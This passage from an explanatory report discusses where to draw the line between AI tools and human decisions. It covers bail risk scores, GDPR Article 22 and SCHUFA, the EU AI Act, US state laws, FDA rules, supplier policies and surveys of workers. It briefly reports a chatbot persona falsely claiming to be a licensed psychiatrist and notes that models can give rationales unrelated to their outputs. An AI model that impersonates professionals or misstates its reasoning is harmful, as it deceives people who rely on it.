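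| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Nobody knows with much confidence what one defendant will do | No |
| The tool works less well for some groups | Errors fall more heavily on one group of defendants | No, if it is accurate for every group |
| People cannot effectively contest the result | A defendant can't argue with patterns in other people's records | Yes |
| People adapt to the rule | Defendants learn which answers lower the score | Only if adapting doesn't spoil the predictions |

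Several of the seven objections are to inaccurate tools, which fits the paper's claim that predictive optimization fails on its own terms. The others concern which options the court considers, what it tries to predict, and how a defendant can object. These problems all remain if a judge simply follows the score. The judge can address the first by asking why the defendant might miss the court date and finding out that he has no way of getting there.

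Wang and colleagues would require developers to justify deploying such a tool. Most of the luggage tool's work would need little justification, because deciding whether a policy covers a stolen camera is a judgment about what has already happened. A version that refused claims because similar travellers had often committed fraud would need a much stronger justification.

### The cost of insisting on a person

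The obvious objection is that human decisions are often slow, costly and biased, and that the right to one doesn't help people who can't get one. Menon himself makes the strongest case for this objection. In his 2025 lecture, he cited an estimate that five to six billion people have no meaningful access to law or justice. Most of their problems are fairly simple, such as disputes over land or between neighbours, but there will never be enough judges and lawyers to handle them all. He put China's caseload at 40 million and India's backlog at some 30 million cases, and argued that courts under such pressure can't insist on what they may regard as ideal processes.

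Menon had just visited a court in Shenzhen where about a hundred judges and a dozen technologists had divided judging into small tasks for AI. Their system extracts the facts, the issues and each side's submissions for the judge, and presents possible ways of resolving the case. Under the Singapore courts' colour scheme, presenting possible resolutions looks closer to red than to green. Menon was nevertheless impressed, and argued that what is right for a court depends on its caseload.

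Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has also urged judges to embrace generative AI to improve access to justice, as Neilson (2026) reports in *‘Work with the grain’*. Human bias strengthens the case for AI, since some judges depart from risk scores in biased ways, as Selbst and colleagues noted. Lubars and Tan cite research on bail as a case where AI could outperform people.

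How much weight a human hearing deserves depends on how long the person would wait for one and what is at stake. Most people would probably prefer a fair automated decision this week to waiting three years for a court to hear a dispute over 800 euros. But speed is a poor reason to deny a defendant a hearing when his liberty is at stake and a judge is available tomorrow. According to Business Standard's summary of Chandrachud's account, the draft rules of India's Supreme Court similarly permit AI for transcription, translation and research, but prohibit it for assessing bail risk or a witness's credibility.

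A common compromise is to let the tool decide first and offer a hearing to anyone who asks. The insurer could do this cheaply, because most travellers with a paid claim won't ask. But travellers who were wrongly refused may not object, because they are ill, don't write well in the insurer's language, or assume that the computer must be right. For refusals of surgery, the insurer would do better to have a person ring the traveller without waiting for a complaint.

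### When the relationship is the service

One reason to keep some work human, even when AI does it well, is that its value depends on who does it. A letter of condolence from a friend loses most of its value if the friend's assistant wrote it, however good the wording.

Developers gave this reason most often for mentoring. One told Choudhuri and colleagues that AI should have no part in it because "relationships are important". For a group of tasks comprising mentoring, communication, learning, research and documentation, the odds that a developer would accept a higher level of AI autonomy were about a third of the odds for writing code (odds ratio 0.33). In Lubars and Tan's 2019 survey, the more social skill people thought a task required, the less of it they wanted to delegate (correlations of about −0.3). Breaking up with a romantic partner was among the tasks on which respondents disagreed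 most.

The mentoring example involves two claims. The first is that a bot passes on explicit knowledge but not the tacit knowledge that juniors pick up from colleagues. This claim is about ability, so a better bot might disprove it. The second is that a junior needs a senior colleague who knows her, takes an interest in her and perhaps speaks up for her when a job comes free. A better bot wouldn't meet that need because it still wouldn't be her colleague.

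People who receive a service don't always want a relationship with the person providing it, though. Another developer in the same survey liked learning from AI because they could ask it questions they would have been embarrassed to ask a more knowledgeable person. A patient might prefer to describe some symptoms to a machine for the same reason. And some people have no mentor or therapist available, so without AI they would get no help.

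Performance reviews are a harder case. Most of the Microsoft managers who told Ulloa and colleagues about their managerial uses of AI had used it to help with employee evaluations. One used it to check employees' results against their priorities, to reduce the manager's own bias. Another used it to rephrase feedback so that the tone matched the intention. Both uses probably improve the review as a document. But if a review is also a way for a manager to show that she has noticed somebody's work, the rephrased feedback may be worth less to the employee, even though it reads better.

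The Business Times column suggests that companies test their choices by publishing which tasks they keep for people. This may reveal that customers thought they were paying a professional to do one of the tasks listed for automation. Most luggage claims would pass this test, since the traveller just wants her money. A frightened traveller calling from a hospital bed probably wants to speak to a person, even if that person can only read out the tool's decision.

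### Skill that fades without practice

Bainbridge's operators lost practice at the job they might suddenly have to take over. A 2025 colonoscopy study is the best-known evidence that something similar may happen to doctors who work with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* as *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

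During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, doctors had its help or not depending on the date of the examination. Researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided examinations from the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

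| Examinations | Number | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

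The study doesn't show that AI caused the lower rate. It was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever getting AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that the heavier workload might explain the lower rate. He also questioned whether doctors with long careers could lose their skill within three months.

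The last row of the table adds to the doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas less often (25.3%) than they had before it arrived (28.4%). Their skill may have declined so far that the AI didn't make up for it, or the patients or the pace of work may have changed for everyone. The gap is also small enough to be chance. Another possibility is that the doctors kept their skill but lost the habit of searching actively. Someone used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less when there isn't one, and may recover after a few unaided sessions. To test this, studies would need to follow doctors for longer and compare them with colleagues who work without AI.

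People at the start of a career may never acquire the skill. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a "severed pipeline," in which companies automate entry-level work because it looks easiest to delegate, and juniors then lack the practice that would have prepared them for hard problems. They recommend keeping a share of that work for juniors to practice on, regardless of the effect on output.

Unlike the other three arguments, the skill argument applies only while somebody still needs the skill. Few insurers would miss a claims handler's ability to convert currencies in her head. But an insurer needs people who can judge a claim if it wants them to review the tool, hear complaints, take over during an outage or notice that an update has made the tool worse.

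Handlers can stay in practice without judging every claim. In the suitcase example, 100 claims cost 2,400 euros when handlers decide them all and 1,600 when the tool does, a difference of 8 euros per claim. If handlers decided one claim in 20 without the tool, the average cost of a claim would rise by 40 cents. The insurer can treat that as the cost of being able to work without the tool. Unaided practice is harder to justify in medicine, where a doctor might miss a growth that AI would have found, so a hospital might prefer to have doctors practise on stored recordings.

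### Work that developers want to keep

Unlike skill, which is useful to an employer, meaning matters primarily to the person doing the job. Choudhuri and colleagues studied how much meaning affects where people want the boundary between AI tools and human decisions.

A survey emailed to 8,000 Microsoft developers drew 448 usable responses. For each area of their work, developers rated how valuable and demanding the tasks were, how much they identified with them, and how accountable they felt for them. They also wrote where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle.

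The developers never picked a level of autonomy. The researchers divided the developers' answers into 1,535 responses about particular tasks. For each response, they had three language models from different companies infer the highest level on the five-level scale that the developer would accept, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Two researchers coded a sample of 67 developers' answers by hand and agreed closely with the models.

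In 74% of responses, the accepted level was 3 or lower, so AI could at most produce work that needs a person's sign-off. Level 4, where the developer can only veto, was accepted in 10%, and full automation in 16%. After accounting for chance and individual taste, three of the four qualities helped predict where developers set the boundary. An odds ratio below 1 means that developers who rated a task one standard deviation higher on that quality were less likely to let AI cross the boundary.

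| Quality of the task | Letting AI act (level 2 to 3) | Letting AI decide (level 3 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | **0.82** | 0.91 |
| Identification with the task | 0.89 | **0.78** |
| Demands | 0.97 | **1.20** |
| Value | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant, and the effects are modest. If a developer would otherwise have a 26% chance of letting AI decide, identifying more strongly with the task lowers that chance to about 22%, and finding the task more demanding raises it to about 30%.

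Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability governs whether AI may act, while identity and demands govern whether it may decide. Their figures only weakly support this. The confidence intervals for accountability overlap a great deal (0.70 to 0.98 for acting, 0.76 to 1.09 for deciding), and accountability had no clear effect in a model of the whole scale. Nearly half of the variation came from differences between individual developers that their ratings did not explain.

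Inferring levels from short answers creates problems. About 8% of the responses fell between two levels, and the researchers counted them at the lower one, so the true share at level 3 or below could be as low as 66%. Oddly, more developers accepted full automation than automation with a veto. Someone who writes one sentence about wanting AI to handle routine tests may not think to mention a veto.

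All 448 developers worked for one company that promotes AI heavily, and they were under 6% of those invited. The researchers argue that the company's enthusiasm makes the remaining refusals more telling. That's plausible, but developers elsewhere may have worse tools, less job security or customers who forbid AI, so they could draw the line in different places.

The result for demanding work is a somewhat doubtful guide to design. One developer who loved coding but was ready to hand it over wrote, "There is simply too much work to do." An overloaded person's willingness to let AI decide is weak evidence that it should. Choudhuri and colleagues distinguish toil, which teaches nothing, from hard work that builds judgment, and warn that a company under pressure will automate both. Their survey measured demands with a single rating, so its results don't separate the two either.

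### Where workers and experts disagree

Other surveys broadly support the link with identity. The product managers whom Ulloa and colleagues studied did not mind handing formatting and meeting summaries to AI, but a former journalist among them refused to let it dilute his or her own voice. Some managers also held back from using AI because their teammates disliked it, while others felt pressure from above to use it. One described people showing off trivial uses because they feared for their jobs. Preferences stated under these pressures partly reflect what is safe to say.

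Lubars and Tan (2019) found less support for meaning as a reason to keep work human. People in their survey were only slightly less willing to delegate tasks they enjoyed for their own sake, and the link was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) presents WORKBank, a database built from the widest survey of this kind. Between January and May 2025, the researchers asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Workers welcomed automation for 46.1% of the tasks, even after the survey had prompted them to think about job losses and enjoyment. Most of those in favour wanted time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28), and in arts, design and media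 they welcomed automation for only 17.1% of tasks.

Workers and experts also rated how much human involvement each task needs, from H1, where the AI agent handles everything, to H5, where it can't function without a person. They chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter, so a wish to protect their work from technology doesn't fully explain their ratings.

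Workers and experts disagreed most where experts saw the least need for people. Experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, the level with the least human involvement, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Editors were the only workers who mostly chose H5 for their own occupation, while experts reserved that level for mathematicians and aerospace engineers. Both groups agreed that tasks at H5 involve a lot of communication with other people.

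Shao and colleagues treat the workers' ratings as preferences, but workers were asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A travel agent who answered "a lot" may have wanted to keep the task, or may have doubted that AI could do it. Among workers who had worries about AI, the most common was distrust of its accuracy. To the extent that such doubts explain the gap between workers and experts, better tools may have narrowed it since early 2025, but the part that comes from enjoyment or pride would remain.

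Even when workers clearly prefer to keep a task, the decision should also depend on how it affects other people. When a developer keeps her favourite task instead of handing it to AI, her employer loses some speed but may get it back if she stays in the job. A patient's health could suffer, however, if a radiologist keeps a favourite task that AI does better. Meaning is a good reason to choose between two arrangements that serve other people about equally well, but a weak reason to give them a worse service.

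### The people the surveys leave out

The respondents in all these surveys were mainly people who do the work or build the tools. The 74% figure does not include the views of the developers' customers, who would pay tax twice if a patch failed, or of the employees who received the AI-assisted performance reviews.

Lubars and Tan's survey comes closest to an exception. In one version, respondents imagined asking somebody else to do a task, such as making a medical diagnosis, which put them roughly in a patient's position. They too mostly wanted a person to lead and AI to assist. But they were members of the public imagining a diagnosis, and they agreed with one another only slightly (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement).

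The insurer could ask its own travellers whether they want a person to decide their claims, provided it asks before they know the result. Someone whose claim has just failed will naturally want a different judge, and someone who has been paid won't care who approved it. The insurer should also include the wait in the question. It is easy to say yes to "Would you like a person to decide?", but a choice between nine minutes with the tool and nine days with a handler shows how much a traveller values the hearing. Her answer may differ for a suitcase and for an operation, and it may change when she is in hospital herself.

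## Boundaries set by law and by model suppliers

The insurer might not be free to offer nine minutes with the tool, even if every traveller preferred it. Legislators, regulators and the model's supplier all rule out some designs before anyone has measured an error rate. Their rules are mostly general, so a designer has to turn each one into something concrete, such as a feature left out of the product, a step where it waits, or a phone number at the bottom of a letter.

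These rules come in four kinds, which differ mainly in when a person has to step in.

| Kind of rule | What the person does | What the designer has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Banned use | Nothing that would make the use legal | A product without the feature |
| Reserved decision | Decides before anything takes effect | A step that only an authorised person can complete |
| Duty of oversight | Watches the tool and can overrule it | Readable output, controls and a way to stop the tool |
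| Right to contest | Reconsiders the decision if the affected person objects | Notice, reasons and a route to somebody who can change the result |

A designer who confuses a law that reserves a decision to people with one that only gives a right to contest it will build the wrong product. If the law reserves refusals of surgery to doctors, as Singapore's courts reserve judgments to judges, an override button is not enough, because a refusal would take effect whenever the doctor did nothing. If the law only gives travellers a right to contest, the tool may refuse a claim, but the insurer has to keep the file and employ somebody who can reopen it.

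### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

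Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could seemingly avoid it by putting a person at the end of the process. A German case tested a version of this. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks. A bank turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked about the data behind it, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The bank could say that its decision wasn't solely automated. If both were right, Article 22 wouldn't have applied to either the score or the bank's decision.

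In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments behind the ruling. First, the German court had found that banks relied heavily on the scores, and that a low one led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). Second, applicants would lose their right to information about the logic behind the score if it did not count as a decision. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the judgment also makes Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

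This is the legal counterpart of the decision hidden inside a preparatory step. Suppose the luggage insurer buys a fraud score from another company. If handlers refuse 97 of every 100 claims that score badly, the seller is probably making decisions under Article 22, whatever its contract calls them, but it probably isn't if they refuse only 40. The Court set no threshold between those rates. The refusal rate is also an imperfect test, since handlers who checked every file carefully would still refuse nearly all the claims flagged by a very accurate score.

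Having an employee approve the tool's decisions without reviewing them doesn't help either. Europe's data protection authorities had already advised that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not a sufficient explanation. A designer who relies on one of the exceptions therefore has to record what the tool used in each case.

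In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that this would abandon the general ban. National governments seem unconvinced too. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to their delegations in February, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The EU does not appear to have amended the article since then.

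The UK has already loosened its own version of this rule, which in effect reserved significant decisions for people. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may leave most of these decisions to software if they offer safeguards, such as letting people contest a decision and have a human review it. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

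### Bans and oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules about the tool itself. Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. One is inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an insurer may not use AI to infer its claims handlers' moods from their webcams, even if a manager checks each result.

Another ban depends on the person's role. Nobody may use AI to predict from profiling or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime, but the police may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A designer of such a tool has to establish what the officer knew before using it.

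Article 14 is the duty of oversight. It covers "high-risk" tools, including those for hiring, credit scoring and many decisions by public authorities. Providers must design such a tool so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
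- disregard or reverse that output in any particular case;
- stop the tool.

The organisation that uses the tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These requirements resemble what a good reviewer needs. Article 14 requires tools that people can oversee effectively, but the one large omission is that it doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch or how a provider should demonstrate that rate. Technical standards may eventually fill this gap.

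The Act also gives designers a reason to limit a tool's role. A tool used in a high-risk area can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. Software that converts CVs into a common format could qualify, but ranking the applicants would disqualify it. The luggage tool seems to fall outside these duties because the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of luggage claims. Article 22 could still apply when the tool refuses a claim.

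Providers now have longer to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The EU institutions agreed to delay the duties on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes a wider package that also revised the rules on AI literacy and prohibited practices. The package came into force on 27 July, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the developer of a hiring tool doesn't have to provide the oversight described in Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout.

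### What three American laws reserve, and to whom

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so individual states reserve particular decisions for humans. Three of their laws differ considerably in how much they let AI tools decide.

| | Illinois, therapy (2025) | California, medical cover (SB 1120, 2024) | California, firing (SB 947, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is reserved | Therapeutic decisions and conversations with clients | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | The final step in discipline or dismissal |
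| For whom | A licensed mental-health professional | A licensed physician or other competent health professional | Any human the employer chooses |
| What the tool may still do | Scheduling, billing, notes, draft treatment plans | Gather and analyse records, and apparently approve care | Supply the main basis for the decision |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Set by the regulator | $500 per violation |

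### Therapy in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* sets different limits on AI for different parts of a therapist's work. AI may handle appointments and insurance paperwork. It may prepare therapy notes, but the client must agree in writing before it records or transcribes a session. It may draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it. It may not make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct any therapeutic communication with a client. The Act defines such communication broadly, including reassurance and empathy in response to distress.

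The therapist also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if she checks the result. This makes even a note-taking tool hard to design. Suppose its summary of a session says that the client "sounded anxious about work". If the client said he was anxious, the tool has only recorded a statement, but if it inferred anxiety from his voice, it has probably detected an emotion. A cautious designer would restrict the summary to what people said, and the therapist would lose an observation that she could easily have corrected if it was wrong.

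Self-help materials are exempt if they "do not purport to offer therapy". A company's claims about a chatbot can therefore matter as much as what the chatbot does, although it isn't clear that an app that responds to users counts as "materials". Particle's *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, a news digest and so a weak source, says the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity.

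Illinois's professional regulator can investigate suspected violations (IDFPR, 2025), but there seem to be no published fines so far. Other states have followed Illinois. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada.

In the first notable lawsuit, filed in May 2026, Pennsylvania relied on a kind of law much older than chatbots. It accused Character Technologies, whose platform Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters, of practising medicine without a licence. According to Mondaq's *Character Flaw* (2026), state investigators talked to a character called Emilie, which claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania, gave an invalid licence number and suggested that it could assess them for depression. In June, Florida sued OpenAI under consumer protection law for allegedly promoting ChatGPT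 as able to diagnose illness.

What users build can involve a company in a decision reserved for humans, even if the company never thought of itself as a health business. The Pennsylvania case may not produce a clear precedent, because Character Technologies was in bankruptcy proceedings by October. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) announced that 40 attorneys general wanted safeguards for users in any sale.

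### Denying medical cover

California's SB 1120 is the law closest to the case of the insurer's hospital claims. Health insurers in California often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Under the statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. A licensed professional must decide whether the care is necessary after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

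The ban lists denials, delays and changes but not approvals, so it follows the same distinction between paying and refusing that suited the luggage tool. An insurer could probably let software approve routine scans at once and pass everything else to a doctor, though the text isn't perfectly clear, because an approval is arguably a determination of medical necessity too. Because the ban includes delays, a tool that only sorts requests could break the law if it put some patients in a slow queue because it classed their treatment as probably unnecessary. Doctors normally have five business days to decide, or 72 hours when the patient's health is in serious danger.

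When an insurer denies a request, its letter to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This probably improves accountability more than a sentence about "meaningful oversight" would, because the doctor can call that person.

Insurers must also open their tools to inspection and periodically review the tools' performance, as the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) reminds them. There seem to be no published penalties for breaking the AI provisions. Insurers denied about a quarter of health claims in California in 2024, according to Word & Brown's *New California Law Prohibits Using AI As Basis To Deny Health Insurance*.

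A comparison by the American Medical Association shows that small differences in wording would move the boundary for the same product. For example, a tool might recommend a denial and a doctor might agree after a quick look.

- In Nebraska, AI may not be the "sole basis" of a denial. The insurer can point to the doctor.
- In Texas, an automated system may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The recommendation itself could be a problem.
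- In Arizona, the medical director must review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The final law doesn't single out AI, so the insurer's compliance depends on what the director did.

Arizona's approach is the hardest of the three to check from outside, but it seems the most sensible, because a hurried doctor who copies a nurse's recommendation harms the patient in the same way as one who copies a computer's.

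California has since applied similar limits to more professions. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that another new law stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs. The word "fully" still allows lawyers to use AI for part of this work, as "solely" does for banks.

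### Firing an employee

SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", becomes operative on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the decision and must tell the employee so in a separate written notice. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

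National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer opens her file, sees that she was on protected leave and stops the dismissal. SB 947 works here because the file contains information the software didn't have. But it also allows the reviewer to corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. The reviewer could count the absences on the timecards, get the same number as the software and approve the dismissal without learning about the leave.

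An earlier draft of SB 947 was stricter. In June 2026, a California Legislature committee analysis described a duty to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final text requires only corroboration. Legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages themselves and left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

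If a proper check takes an hour of a manager's time, costing $60, an employer saves money by skipping it whenever the chance of a $500 penalty is below 12%. The actual risk is greater, since one dismissal can involve several violations and a court can award damages and legal fees. Once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system, the Act also requires the employer to prove that it complied or that it didn't "primarily" rely on the output. The Act doesn't define "primarily", but an employer without records will find either hard to prove.

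SB 947 covers much less than the bill of the same name that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. The older bill would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, and to independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new law leaves out hiring, so it would not cover the screening tool that removed 450 job applicants from the manager's queue. Elletson (2025) quotes Newsom's complaint that the older bill burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

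### Decision support that a doctor can check

US medical-device law uses an incentive. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may want evidence before a company can sell it. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA explains the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The software has to meet four conditions:

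- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to the patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she needn't rely primarily on it.

Suppose a program advises a lower dose of a drug. If it also shows the patient's kidney result, the relevant guideline passage and a warning that the patient's weight is missing from the record, the doctor can check the advice in a minute, and the program may well qualify for an exemption from device regulation. A program that shows only the new dose won't qualify, so its maker may face regulation. Giving doctors the evidence they need to check the advice can therefore save the maker a great deal of time and money. Breast-screening AI can't qualify, however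 well it explains its results, because it analyses images.

The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is, since a doctor in an emergency may have no time to check the software's recommendation. Before the 2026 revision, the FDA expected exempt software to offer several options. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. This spares doctors some lists padded with bad alternatives, and it also shifts their role from choosing among options towards approving a recommendation.

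The incentive has two weaknesses. First, the exemption depends on how the maker intends doctors to use the software, and nobody has to measure whether doctors look at the evidence. Second, a language model can write a convincing rationale that had little to do with its recommendation. Linking to the actual guideline and kidney result is much safer, because the doctor can check them without trusting the model's explanation.

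### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

A company that builds on somebody else's model accepts the supplier's usage policy. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 sets extra requirements for consumer-facing products in law, healthcare, finance, employment, insurance and a few other fields. If such a product gives advice or makes subjective decisions that directly affect people, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision" before it becomes final. The company must also disclose its use of AI.

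OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also forbids "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, finance and credit, insurance, law and medicine. The second rule doesn't require the person reviewing a hiring or lending decision to be qualified, whereas Anthropic's policy does.

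Because of this difference, switching suppliers might move the boundary in the luggage tool's design, even if EU law and the tool's error rate stay the same. Anthropic's policy names insurance claims processing, so an insurer using Claude would have to ask whether a tool that pays for suitcases by itself is making decisions that need a professional's review. With an OpenAI model, the insurer could argue that paying 400 euros for a suitcase isn't a high-stakes decision.

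Suppliers can verify only part of this. They can usually scan the text that passes through their models, and they can easily recognise instructions telling a model to act as a tenant's lawyer. If an agent's request to transfer money is confirmed within half a second, probably nobody approved it. But suppliers can't see whether a solicitor spent an hour on a draft letter or forwarded it unread. They see even less when the customer has negotiated strict limits on data storage or reaches the model through another company's cloud. Suppliers mostly have to trust what customers tell them, and cut off access if they learn it was false.

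### Nominal reviewers and vague rules

Most of these rules require a person to be involved, and an organisation can often satisfy the wording with someone who barely looks at the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of a software system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process applied to common, inexpensive tests that patients had already had. A doctor had signed off each rejection, so a law against denials made solely by AI would have had little effect.

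SB 1120 would be harder to satisfy with a 1.2-second review, because it names what the doctor must consider. Nobody can read a patient's history in that time, so an ordinary log of when she opened the file and when she signed would be strong evidence of a violation. A rule about the evidence a reviewer must examine is easier to enforce than one about her state of mind. But it doesn't guarantee a good decision, since she can open every document without absorbing any of it. Regulators could also ask for the results of planted-error tests, which none of these laws requires.

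Legislators could instead require a minimum review time, such as two minutes per file, but an insurer could meet it by leaving each file open while the doctor did something else. A standard like "draws strongly" is harder to evade because a court can examine what happened. However, under such a standard a company doesn't know in advance whether it has complied. A large bank can pay lawyers to work this out, while a small developer may withdraw, as Ash reportedly did in Illinois.

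Whether the withdrawal is a loss depends on what the tool's users do next. Some may find a licensed therapist. Others may be unable to afford one and could turn to a general chatbot that does not claim to offer therapy and has fewer safeguards for people in distress. The Illinois law protects the first group better than the second. A state unsure about this can try a small-scale exception before writing a general rule, as Utah is doing with an AI tool that renews some prescriptions.

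## How design teams reach a decision

Laws and suppliers' policies rule out some boundaries for the luggage tool but leave the insurer with many others. The team has to choose one, usually with a deadline and after a manager has promised the board that the company will use AI. Measuring error rates won't help much if the team has picked the wrong job for the tool.

Michigan's unemployment agency used an AI fraud detector called MiDAS for over two years before realising that it had falsely flagged more than 90% of its cases, according to *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024). The guidebook traces many failures in public agencies to early decisions about which problem to solve and how. By the time a team discusses the limits of its data, it has invested in one idea and is reluctant to consider others.

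### Six steps from a problem to a boundary

For the luggage insurer, a careful process might go like this:

1. Choose the problem. Travellers complain that claims take three weeks. "We need an AI claims tool" would be a poor starting point, because it already contains the answer.
2. Study the work as people actually do it. The team sits with the handlers for a few days and finds that a typical claim spends 16 of its 21 days waiting for the airline's report on the missing bag.
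3. List candidate uses, including dull ones. The tool could chase airlines for reports, read receipts, estimate losses, pay claims or refuse them.
4. Score each use by its benefit, its difficulty and the harm its mistakes would do.
5. Decide with the people affected, including handlers and travellers whose claims the insurer has refused.
6. Write down what the tool may do, where it must stop, and who owns the result.

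The second step changes the project, because a tool that decided every claim instantly would save five days at most, while one that sent airlines reminders could shorten the other 16. Its mistakes would also be easy to fix, since an unnecessary reminder does little harm.

Scoring can go wrong if the team only adds up the points. Suppose it rates each use from 1 to 5 for benefit, ease and reversibility. Automatic refusals might get 5, 5 and 1, a total of 11, while reminders to airlines get 3, 3 and 4, a total of 10. Refusals rank higher even though their mistakes are harder to undo. It is safer to remove unlawful or unacceptable uses first, then compare the rest, using the cost rule where the team has the numbers.

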